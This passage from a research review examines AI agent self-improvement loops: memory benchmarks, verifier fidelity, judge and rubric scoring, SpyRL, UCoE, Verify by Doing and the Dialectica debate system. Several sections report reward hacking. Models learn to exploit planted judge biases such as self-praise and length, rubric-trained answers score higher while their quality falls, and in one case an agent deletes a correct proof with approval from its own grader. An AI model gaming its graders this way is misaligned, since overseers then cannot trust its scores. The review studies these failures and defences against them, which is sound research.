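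Most of the harmful skills were relevant to the task. In 86 of the 125 failures, the skill led the agent to omit or get wrong something the task required, such as a calculation or an output format. The most common source of extra cost, in 67 of the 182 cases, was excessive checking, because the agent treated a skill's checklist as compulsory.

Dong and colleagues were looking for bad cases among thousands of possible pairings, so these counts are not failure rates. They used a successful run with no skill as the comparison in only 38 of the 125 failures. The other 87 show that a different skill worked better, which is a weaker finding. Most of the skills came from benchmark designers and public sharing sites. The study is good evidence that a plausible instruction can mislead an agent, but it does not establish how often agents are misled by skills they wrote themselves.

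*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) presents KEEL, a system designed to keep bad lessons out of an agent's skills by tying each claim in a skill to specific test results. KEEL confirms a claim only after it has helped in a later task, and hides it if later results contradict it. Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 groups, each ordered from easy to hard. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.7% of the tasks with KEEL and 44.0% without any stored knowledge, though the average cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.80. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 37.3% to 28.9% with KEEL. Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble applying the extra material, and perhaps also writing it. Each model attempted each task once, in a fixed order, so a different order could change the results.

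### The same session with and without memory

An agent that does better in its tenth session than in its first may have learned something, or the tenth task may have been easier. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) separates these explanations by running the later session twice. For example, a user might tell an agent that invoices above €500 need a second signature, then ask in a later session for an €800 invoice without repeating the rule. In one run the agent can use what it saved earlier, and in the other the benchmark blocks access to it. The prompt, tools, grader and random seed are the same in both runs.

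The benchmark clears the agent's working context between sessions, so the rule can reach the later session only through saved files or memories. If S_on and S_off are the average scores with and without access, each from 0 to 1, the contribution of memory is

Δ = S_on − S_off.

Both runs use the same model on the same task, so neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the gap. Xue and colleagues still call the comparison a strong control but not a causal proof. They add control sessions with irrelevant or outdated information and inspect the records to see whether the agent saved, retrieved and used the right material.

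The benchmark has 26 scenarios with 204 sessions in total. All seven models tested in the Hermes agent software scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher with memory. The effect also depended on the software. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, memory raised the score by 0.13 in Hermes but lowered it by 0.08 in another system, Agent-Zero, and by 0.27 on the scenarios that required remembering facts. A third system, nanobot, also gained 0.13, but its records gave less evidence that the agent had used its memory as intended.

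Across the seven models in Hermes, the gain was larger for facts such as a user's preferences (0.23 to 0.37) than for multi-step procedures (0.03 to 0.19). An agent without memory cannot know a user's private rule, so memory should almost always help with facts. The gain on procedures is closer to what people mean by expertise. In six of the 26 scenarios, the benchmark puts the information in memory beforehand, so those scenarios test whether the agent looks it up rather than whether it learned it.

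The gap between an agent's scores with and without memory can widen even when the agent hasn't improved, so readers also need the score with memory. When Xue and colleagues changed how Hermes stores and retrieves information, the gap with MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 0.13 to 0.15. The average score with memory stayed at 0.66, and the gap grew because the score without memory fell from about 0.53 to 0.51. The change was also smaller than the variation between runs. Requiring the agent to check its memory before certain actions widened the gap to 0.17 but lowered the score with memory to 0.55.

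### When the world responds to the new version

People may adapt to an agent once it is in use, and comparing the agent with its memory on and off doesn't capture this. Suppose an agent saves shoppers 10% on average by bargaining with sellers. A new version opens with much lower offers and saves 14% in tests against recorded seller behaviour. After its release, sellers raise their asking prices in response, and the saving falls to 8%.

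Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use the term Improvement Fidelity for how well gains in testing match gains in use. Let π be the agent's current policy, meaning its way of acting, and π′ the proposed replacement. J_V(π) is the verifier's score for the policy. M[π] is the world as it behaves once π is in use, and J(π; M[π]) is how well the policy does there. The proxy gain Δ_V and the deployment gain Δ_* are

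Δ_V = J_V(π′) − J_V(π),

Δ_* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π]).

In the bargaining example, the proxy gain is 14 − 10 = 4 points and the deployment gain is 8 − 10 = −2 points. The verifier scored its tests correctly, and the agent did not tamper with it. A hidden audit would also miss this loss unless its tests included sellers who adapt.

Improvement Fidelity counts errors only on the updates that a loop actually proposes. Wang and colleagues show that a verifier can be accurate on average and still be wrong about every update the loop proposes. In their example, 101 policies, numbered 0 to 100, have true values of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The verifier scores every policy correctly except 50 and 51, whose values it swaps. Its average error is about 0.0002, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.99999 with the true one.

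Suppose the agent is running policy 51 and the loop proposes replacing it with policy 50. The verifier reports a gain of 0.01, but the true change is a loss of 0.01. If the loop only ever proposes this replacement, the verifier is wrong every time. With n policies, the average error is 2/[n(n − 1)], so adding policies can make the average error arbitrarily small without correcting any of the loop's decisions.

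The loss from the wrong decision also shrinks as n grows, so the construction proves that the proxy can get the direction of change wrong, but not that the harm is large. A guarantee requires bounding the verifier's worst error, not just its average error. If no policy's score is off by more than ε, the proxy gain is off by at most 2ε, so any true gain or loss larger than 2ε has the same sign under the proxy.

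The loop in this example proposes exactly the update that the verifier misjudges, so the verifier fails even though nothing adapts to the agent. Wang and colleagues used simulations to test for adaptation as a separate cause of error. They studied 90 decisions, 30 each in Kuhn poker, the slightly larger Leduc poker, and Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations. In each decision the loop could choose among several updates or keep the current version. In 51 of the 90, none of the choices the verifier rated highest was among the best in deployment.

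A separate experiment with Leduc poker varied how long the opponents had to adapt. Among updates that the verifier scored as improvements, 2.5% made the agent worse when opponents adjusted once, and 51.7% did when opponents adjusted eight times. A test soon after release could therefore show a real gain that later disappears.

### Spending a small budget of realistic tests

Testing every update against opponents or users who have had time to adapt often takes too many resources, so Wang and colleagues' method, PIVOT-KG, selects which updates to test. From earlier decisions for which both the proxy and deployment gains are known, it estimates how far the verifier tends to be off for each kind of update, then corrects the verifier's scores for the new candidates. It next picks the test expected to improve the final choice most for the resources used. Each test runs the current and proposed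 versions under matched conditions, and the result can also change the estimates for similar candidates. When the budget runs out, the method chooses the version with the highest expected gain, or keeps the current one.

Suppose the corrected estimates are a gain of 5 for update A, 4 for update B and −6 for update C, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1. Without further tests, the method would choose A. Testing C would add almost nothing to the expected gain of the final choice because C is very unlikely to beat A. If the three errors are independent and normally distributed and a test is exact, testing A raises that expected gain by only about 0.08. Testing B raises it by about 0.76, because B is uncertain enough that it could turn out better than A. If the tests require the same resources, the method tests B first.

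The table compares PIVOT-KG with choosing tests at random. Regret is the difference between the best available deployment gain and the chosen version's gain, so lower is better. Its scale differs between simulations. In the poker and Melting Pot rows, opponents have longer to adapt, except where marked.

| Simulation | Tests per decision | Regret, random tests | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
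|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| Melting Pot, short adaptation | 5 | 1.035 | 1.610 | −0.575 (−1.042 to −0.180) |
| HighwayEnv driving, first version | 1 | 0.0492 | 0.0718 | −0.0226 (−0.0439 to −0.0008) |
| HighwayEnv driving, first version | 2 | 0.0422 | 0.0374 | 0.0049 (−0.0088 to 0.0199) |
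| HighwayEnv driving, redesigned | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

PIVOT-KG clearly helped in Leduc poker and in the redesigned driving test, but made almost no difference in Kuhn poker. The main Melting Pot result is unresolved because its interval includes a large benefit and some harm. The main result from MetaDrive, a second driving simulator, is also unresolved. Random testing did better in two secondary comparisons. The strongest driving result came after two earlier HighwayEnv experiments had been inconclusive at their main budgets, so an independent repeat would be useful.

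In the main Melting Pot experiment, PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the two most important updates in 90% of decisions, but its regret was still not reliably lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tests were sometimes too noisy to separate the best candidates. Retesting the leading candidates may then help more than testing another candidate.

All the experiments were simulated, including those that stood in for deployment, and the paper describes no language-model agents in them. The researchers could also generate as many calibration examples as they needed. The redesigned driving test used 40 earlier decisions, each with eight candidate updates. To collect comparable data, a company with real users would have to release many updates, including harmful ones, and wait for people to adapt to each.

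## Open-ended answers: improvement scored by judge models and rubrics

Stories, summaries and advice have no built-in score like winnings in poker, so most researchers use a judge model to score them. This lets a self-improvement loop run on almost any written task, but it also adds a new way to fail, because an answer can score higher without being any better.

### From a verdict to a training signal

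The model first writes several answers to one request. The judge compares or grades them, training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred ones, and the updated model writes the next batch. A loop that doesn't change the weights can instead save the preferred answer and a lesson from it.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model as both writer and judge. This needs no outside grader, but it makes the model's progress as a writer depend on its ability as a judge. If the model mistakes confident writing for good writing, it scores its own confident answers too highly and then trains on them, much as R-Zero's majority votes trained the Solver on its most common errors.

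Many later systems give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular request. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion k a weight w_k, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

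R = [Σ w_k g_k (positive weights) + Σ |w_k|(1 − g_k) (negative weights)] / Σ |w_k|.

Suppose a question about a painkiller has a rubric with weights of 5 for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for warning about alcohol and −2 for recommending a brand. An answer that states the dose, omits the warning and recommends no brand earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Adding a sentence that warns about alcohol would raise the reward to 1, even if the rest of the answer were confusing or contained an error that the rubric didn't mention.

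### How the score can rise while quality stays flat

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

J = Q + B + ε,

where Q is the true quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training keeps raising the average of B while the average of Q stays flat or falls.

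Suppose a judge adds one point to an answer's quality score for every 200 words. An agent writes four pieces of advice, all with a quality of 6, at lengths of 200, 250, 350 and 400 words. They score 7, 7.25, 7.75 and 8. The loop trains the agent to write like the winner, so its typical length rises from 300 words to 400. If length grows by 100 words in each of five rounds, the typical length reaches 800 words and the average score rises from 7.5 to 10, while the quality stays at 6.

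In practice, drafts also differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. Suppose quality and the length bonus are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s_Q and s_B. Then quality accounts on average for a share s_Q²/(s_Q² + s_B²) of the score gained by picking the highest-scoring draft. If s_B is twice s_Q, that share is one fifth. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer does no harm here, because it doesn't change which draft is picked.

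Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge to observe reward hacking directly. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded answers against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a set format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total and recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately. The small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments.

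Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1. In another experiment, the self-praise bonus lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while the score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a different judge model, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suggest that the model's new habits happened to suit the second judge too. A second judge therefore offers limited protection against a bias it shares.

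The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The earliest exploitation began at step 68, and the latest, which involved self-praise, began at step 478. A self-improvement loop would probably lead a model to exploit a preference for length early, since thorough answers are often long.

### Answers chosen to mislead the judge

In a November 2026 test, the self-play survey by Yu and colleagues measured how often judges choose the better of two answers when the worse one looks better on the surface. It gave nine judges 150 pairs, 50 each for length, formatting and tone, with and without a rubric. The table shows results for five of the judges. Random guessing would score 0.50.

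| Judge | Length, without → with rubric | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 | 0.50 → 0.84 |
| RM-R1 (trained as a judge) | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.65 |

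Rubrics helped all nine judges with all three kinds of pair. But the low scores without rubrics are not typical error rates, because *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deliberately kept hard pairs that could mislead a judge. To test for surface bias, it kept pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would get every pair chosen for length wrong, though it might do quite well on ordinary answers. However, a self-improvement loop may steadily produce more of these misleading answers.

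Rubrics also help more when people write them. In the RubricBench experiments, judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The model-written rubrics covered explicit instructions well but often missed requirements that a request only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly visitors. An agent that writes its own rubrics would therefore lose much of the protection that rubrics offer.

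### Training against a rubric

A rubric that helps a judge compare two existing answers may work less well once a model trains on the judge's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They also graded the answers with a panel of three frontier models from different companies, not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

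With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

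Scores on HealthBench, which came from neither the training judge nor the panel, support this reading. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Rubric training can therefore produce real gains, but the training score doesn't show when they have stopped.

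The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things, implied a claim without stating it, or gave a related idea in place of the required one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions.

A better judge also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's when they compared the answers without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to rubrics that mostly reward the presence of content, which favours long answers full of claims, but their evidence is correlational.

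*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends against reward hacking by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model does not optimise the same rubric throughout. Every 20 steps, it also compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a widening gap as a sign of reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

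Using a judge from another model family also guards against self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or family. This bias is hard to measure on open-ended tasks because the judge's own model may have written the better answer. Comparing several families, as Mahmoud and colleagues do, reduces the risk but doesn't show how large the bias is. It also doesn't remove biases that all the families share, such as a preference for longer answers.

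### A game with a known answer

SpyRL, a training method from July 2026 (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *From RLVR to RLSVR*), changes the task so that part of it has a correct answer. It is based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Five copies of a model receive the same writing or summarising task, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with a fifth of the text missing. All five write an answer, read one another's answers and vote on who the spy is.

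The software assigned the spy, so it can check every vote exactly. A correct vote earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive. If the spy receives m_s votes, the other four average m̄ votes and player j receives m_j, the rewards are

spy: −β(m_s − m̄),

player j: (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄),

where β and λ set the strength of each effect. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one other player gets two, and β and λ both equal 1. Then m̄ is 0.5, so the spy earns −2.5, the other suspect earns −0.875 and the remaining three earn 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero. Training alternates between improving the voters and improving the writers.

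The rules verify only who the spy is. The method assumes that missing information makes an answer worse and that voters notice this for the right reasons. The algorithm's notes label the writers' reward as non-verifiable, and the voters' instructions tell them to look for shallow stories, weak craft and low creativity. The voters are still judges with a rubric, although training against a known answer grounds their judgments. A writer could also avoid suspicion by repeating details from the prompt that the spy lacks, without writing a better story.

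The best outside evidence comes from a blind test with people. Four versions of Qwen3-4B answered 400 writing prompts, and ten PhD students each ranked the anonymous answers to 40 of them. They placed the SpyRL version above the untrained model 80% of the time on one benchmark and 85% on the other. Each prompt had only one reader, so agreement between readers can't be measured. On summaries of government reports, a measure of overlap with reference summaries rose from 30.2 to 36.7.

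These results show that readers liked the stories better, but the cause is less certain. Accuracy on a maths benchmark reached 79.5% with the spy and 71.6% without it, but this doesn't establish how much the spy contributed to writing. The gains also depended on the training material. A version trained on maths won only 40.9% of writing comparisons with the untrained model, so the game had made its writing worse.

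Word overlap doesn't establish that a summary is accurate. Similarly, the vote doesn't penalise a false belief that all five players share. This matters more for advice than for stories, because an adviser with all the relevant documents can still weigh them badly.

### Testing the judge on damaged answers

*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* describes an October 2026 method, UCoE, that tests the judge before relying on it. A language model proposes several grading programs, each of which scores an answer on a set of criteria and combines the scores. UCoE then damages each existing answer in one way, for example by removing required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. A good grading program should score the undamaged version higher.

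UCoE chooses the program whose lowest detection rate across the three kinds of damage is highest. Suppose program A detects them 95%, 90% and 55% of the time, and program B detects them 78%, 75% and 72% of the time. A has the higher average, 80% against 75%, but UCoE picks B. For any mix of these kinds of damage, B should choose correctly at least 72% of the time, while A's rate could fall to 55%.

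During use, the chosen grading program identifies one weakness in a draft and the agent makes one repair. The program then decides whether to return the draft or the revision. An accepted repair can become a note for later tasks. From time to time, the method proposes a new program, which replaces the current one only if it does better on damaged answers.

Across six benchmarks, a judge model preferred Qwen3-8B's answers with UCoE to its direct answers 59.0% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and the figure for the larger Qwen3.8-27B was 57.2%. The judge was also a Qwen model, and for the larger agent it had written the comparison answers that UCoE used to find criteria, so part of the gain may come from matching the judge's preferences. GPT-4.1, which is from another model family, gave a more independent check on one benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the smaller agent's score rose from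 7.0 to 10.2.

Gains were smaller on tasks with definite answers. Qwen3-8B rose from 30.0% to 34.7% on a test of checkable instructions and from 56.5% to 59.2% on hard maths, while its programming score stayed at 21.6%. In a separate experiment, a coding agent completed 17 of 75 spreadsheet tasks with UCoE and 13 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Most of the improvement also came from repairing the current answer rather than from changes to the agent. On Arena-Hard, where 50% means no difference, full UCoE reached 58.3%. It reached 56.7% with repairs but no stored notes, and only 50.8% with stored notes but no repairs. These results are therefore better evidence that checking and revising helps than that the agent learns from experience.

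The damaged answers cover only the faults that someone thought to create. In one real case, the grading program flagged a correct step in a mathematical argument. The agent then deleted the whole argument, leaving only the final answer, and the program accepted this as an improvement. The same program had diagnosed the fault and approved the repair, so there was no independent check to catch the mistake.

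### Inspecting the work itself

A judge that only reads an agent's report may miss what the agent did. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an Evaluator uses tools to examine files and the state of applications. If the task is to build a budget workbook, for instance, it can read the cells and recalculate the totals instead of only checking that the right headings are there.

The November 2026 method runs for three rounds on each task, with two attempts per round. After each round, an editor proposes changes to the instructions of the Actor, which does the task, and of the Evaluator. A new Evaluator replaces the old one only if a fixed reviewer finds the new one's reports better supported, whichever Evaluator's reports are shown first. The method keeps a change to the Actor only if an output from the changed Actor wins the comparison, so that the change isn't credited for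 a good earlier output.

The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs. Standard deviations are about one to three points. AutomationBench checks the saved state of business applications, τ³ Banking checks actions and account records against policy, and GDPval consists of professional documents.

| Method | AutomationBench (600 tasks) | τ³ Banking (97 tasks) | GDPval (133 tasks) |
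|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Verify by Doing without new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed Evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the real benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

The agent saw the benchmark scores only in the last row, so the first two columns are good outside evidence. GDPval is weaker evidence because another language model graded the documents, using official rubrics and expert examples. The comparison with six attempts matters most because Verify by Doing also makes six attempts, though it uses more computing on inspection and review.

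The method assumes that the evidence of success is visible and that the Evaluator interprets it correctly. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose an output that failed. Irreversible actions are also a problem, because the method needs to repeat the task from the same starting point. It can also miss effects that appear later.

Lin and colleagues reset both sets of instructions after every task, so no changes carry over to the next task and the agent isn't yet self-improving. It is still unknown whether the revised checks would help on other tasks.

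### The case for judges

Judge models agree with people fairly well, and people sometimes disagree with one another. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two sets of human labels matched on 90.4% of criteria, even after researchers removed the roughly 6% that were ambiguous or unverifiable. The judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched human graders about as well as human graders matched each other in earlier studies.

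In the SpyRL writing test, the students agreed with 91.0% of the wins that GPT-4o gave SpyRL, and GPT-4o agreed with 93.8% of the wins that the students gave SpyRL. These figures make GPT-4o look somewhat more reliable than it is, because the students preferred SpyRL in about 78% of all comparisons. If the figures cover those same comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the students about 88% of the time, while a judge that always chose SpyRL would have agreed with them about 78% of the time.

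Judge models also cost far less than people. Wang, Shi and colleagues spent about $900 on GPT-4o to grade answers against rubrics over 50 training steps of 1,024 answers each, or less than two cents per answer. The resulting model was slightly better than SpyRL's, winning just over 51% of comparisons on each of two writing benchmarks, though GPT-4o may have favoured a model trained to satisfy it. The human labels for the agent criteria took about 500 hours of skilled work. Having people grade all 51,200 answers during training would be too slow, but they could read a few hundred to check the judge.

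The strongest argument is that grading an answer can be easier than producing one. On AutomationBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 22.3% of tasks in one attempt. When it chose among six of its own attempts, its choice passed 31.2% of the time with the initial Evaluator and 35.8% with the final one. Both Evaluators graded the same attempts, so the extra 4.6 points came from better grading. The 35.8% is close to the 37.0% that the full method reached by also changing the Actor.

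A judge's advantage over the writer depends on the answer containing something the judge can check. For example, a grader can add up a column of expenses without knowing how to build the whole workbook. A judge with the same knowledge as the writer has far less of an advantage when choosing between two pollution policies, because the choice requires much the same judgement about costs, fairness and risk as writing one.

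## Learning by discussion: a claim of expertise without an answer key

Bailey's Dialectica is designed to make agents better at contested policy questions by having them talk to one another. No score guides the learning. Afterwards, a judge model compares answers from agents that held their discussions under different conditions. Bailey concludes that discussion, combined with reflection and self-editing, is a practical way to build expertise where nobody can mark the answers.

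### How the discussions change an agent

Seven agents take part, each with its own persona: an academic researcher, a carbon trading advocate, a civil society advocate, an environmental scientist, an Indigenous rights advocate, a macroeconomist and a "technology positivist". They discuss nine questions about carbon markets, such as whether offset projects should go ahead quickly even if consultation with local people is imperfect. Each question gets five rounds, plus opening and closing statements. The agents are asked to stay true to their worldviews, but they aren't asked to win, persuade or agree.

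After each round, every agent writes a private reflection on what worked, what surprised it and what to change. The model then merges the agent's reflections on that topic into a summary of lessons. Before the next statement, the software searches the agent's notes and adds the best matches to its prompt. Each note scores 0.6R + 0.4I, where R is its similarity in meaning to the search query and I is its importance (1 for high, 0.6 for medium and 0.3 for low). A high-importance note with a similarity of 0.5 therefore ranks above a low-importance note with a similarity of 0.9 (0.70 versus 0.66).

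In some conditions the agent can also edit its own persona, which Bailey calls context evolution. By default, an agent becomes eligible to do this after three discussions and two summarised topics. The model may then propose changes, but the software applies them only to permitted fields, such as worldview, priorities and debating style. The agent's listed areas of expertise and the model's weights stay fixed.

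The edits can be large. The Indigenous rights advocate started with three priorities and ended one run with 17, including "measurable equity metrics" and "iterative design processes". The environmental scientist also started with three, the first of which was "ecological integrity above all". By the last discussion, eight new priorities about adaptive metrics, governance and equity had replaced all three. Bailey describes this agent as reframing its position without abandoning ecological integrity. The agent still mentions the idea in its statements but no longer lists it as a priority.

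### What "implicit meta-reinforcement learning" adds

Bailey calls this process implicit meta-reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people design the rule that turns experience into better behaviour. In meta-reinforcement learning, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) define it in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, training produces part or all of that rule. An inner loop with parameters θ learns each task, and an outer loop adjusts θ to maximise

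J(θ) = E[Σ G(τ)],

where G(τ) is the reward from attempt τ, the sum covers the attempts that count, and E is the average over tasks. For example, a robot cook could practise in many kitchens until it was good at learning its way around a new one.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a language model. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failure. Training rewards each reflection according to how well the next attempt goes, so the model learns to write reflections that help. Its success rates were higher than those of ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on WebShop.

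Dialectica also has two levels. Bailey writes the slower one as

P_{k+1} = P_k ⊕ ΔP_k,

where P_k is the guidance in the agent's prompt after k edits, ΔP_k is the next proposed edit, and ⊕ applies only the permitted changes. A rule with settings ψ proposes each edit. These settings include the instructions for reflecting and the list of editable fields, and Bailey states that they stay fixed throughout. So Dialectica lacks both the learned rule and the reward that define meta-reinforcement learning.

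According to Bailey, criticism, agreement and contradiction act as an implicit signal. They give the agent something to respond to, but they don't establish which response would be an improvement. An agent changes its prompt in the same way whether it gives in to a mistaken objection or accepts a sound one.

If the label is accurate, reflections should shape an agent's next statement, criticism should prompt new ideas, and the agent's position should develop consistently. But the software inserts recent reflections into the prompt for the next statement, so any model that follows its prompt would tend to confirm the first of these predictions. "Agents that edit their own prompts after discussion" describes the mechanism equally well, without implying that the edits move towards a goal.

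A fixed rule for rewriting prompts can still work if something checks the results. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026), an untrained model rewrote another agent's instructions for household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent's success rate on tasks that involved cooling an object rose from 13.3% to 42.4%. The model could see which attempts had succeeded. The researchers also kept the best of ten rewrites on a fixed set of tasks, and this selection somewhat inflates the gain. Dialectica's agents had neither success feedback nor this kind of selection.

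### The tournament

Bailey ran the discussions with two models, Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's o4-mini, each under five conditions. Agents in the baseline condition carried nothing over from the discussions. The others had memory alone, memory with web search, memory with persona editing, or all three. Afterwards, the agents answered policy questions without using the web. Each contest compared two agents with the same persona, so an economist never competed with an environmental scientist.

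GPT-4.1 judged the anonymous answers in random order. It gave 35% of the weight to depth of knowledge, 25% each to evidence and strategic thinking, and 15% to the treatment of affected groups. Human judges compared a random 20% of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 80% of them. Qwen3-30B judged all the contests again and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 84%. Bailey gives the number of contests per tournament as 1,000 in one place and 800 in another.

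The table shows the Elo ratings, with each agent's AlphaRank mass in brackets. The pooled tournament included three conditions from each model. Ratings are comparable only within a tournament.

| Condition | Qwen3-30B | o4-mini | Pooled: Qwen3-30B | Pooled: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1143 (0) | 1094 (0) | 976 (0) | 1173 (0) |
| Memory | 1136 (0) | 1170 (0.25) | 1066 (0) | 1376 (0.5) |
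| Memory and web | 1110 (0) | 1204 (0.016) | – | – |
| Memory and editing | 1294 (0.5) | 1234 (0.263) | – | – |
| Memory, editing and web | 1316 (0.5) | 1278 (0.471) | 1114 (0) | 1451 (0.5) |

For Qwen, the agent with all three features is rated 173 Elo points above the baseline. By the Elo formula, it should win about 73% of its contests with the baseline, counting a tie as half a win.

Bailey also used the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which gives each agent a strength s. The probability that agent i beats agent j is

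e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j) + ν√(e^(s_i) e^(s_j))),

where ν sets how common ties are. This method fits all the results together, so the order of the contests doesn't matter, as it does with Elo. Leaving out ties, it gives the full Qwen agent a 74% chance of beating the baseline. Bailey suggests that it also preserves circles like those in rock-paper-scissors. But Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, point out that a model of this kind forces the results into a single ranking.

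*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaRank, which can represent such circles. The method models populations of players who occasionally switch to an agent that does better against the current opposition. An agent's mass is the share of time that the populations use it in the long run. The two Qwen agents with editing each had half the mass, and the full agent had the largest mass for o4-mini. In the pooled tournament, however, the full o4-mini agent tied for first with the one that had only memory.

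That tie fits poorly with the other measures. The full agent's lead of 75 Elo points implies it should win about 61% of its contests with the memory-only agent. If it did so consistently, the simulated populations would normally end up containing only the full agent.

### Which ingredient made the difference

Part of the gap between the baseline and the other agents may come from their test prompts. The baseline agents' prompt contained their role and a request for a thoughtful answer. The other agents also received a background, a worldview, priorities, areas of expertise and their notes, with an instruction to show accumulated knowledge and strategic thinking developed through experience. A comparison with the baseline therefore tests the longer prompt as well as the learning.

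The memory-only agents are a better control because they used the same prompt template as the agents with editing. Memory alone barely changed Qwen's rating, which was 1143 without it and 1136 with it. Adding editing raised the rating to 1294, an expected win rate of 71% against the memory-only agent. The longer template alone therefore cannot explain Qwen's gain.

The results for o4-mini are less clear. Memory alone added 76 points to the baseline, and editing added another 64. In the pooled tournament, memory alone added 203 points, while editing and web search together added only 75 more. Those 203 points could come from the notes, the longer prompt or both. Bailey identifies editing as the main source of improvement, which fits the results for Qwen much better than those for o4-mini.

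None of these comparisons isolates the effect of discussion. The agents with memory alone also took part in discussions, so comparing them with the agents with editing shows the effect of editing after a discussion, but not whether the edits needed the other agents. A useful control would have the model read the nine questions and rewrite each persona the same number of times on its own. If those agents did equally well, the discussion would have been unnecessary.

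### Many contests, one set of discussions

Bailey describes only one series of discussions for each combination of model and condition. Another series could have gone differently, for instance if one agent had made a persuasive point early on and the others had built it into their personas. The seven agents aren't independent repeats, because they all heard the same conversation.

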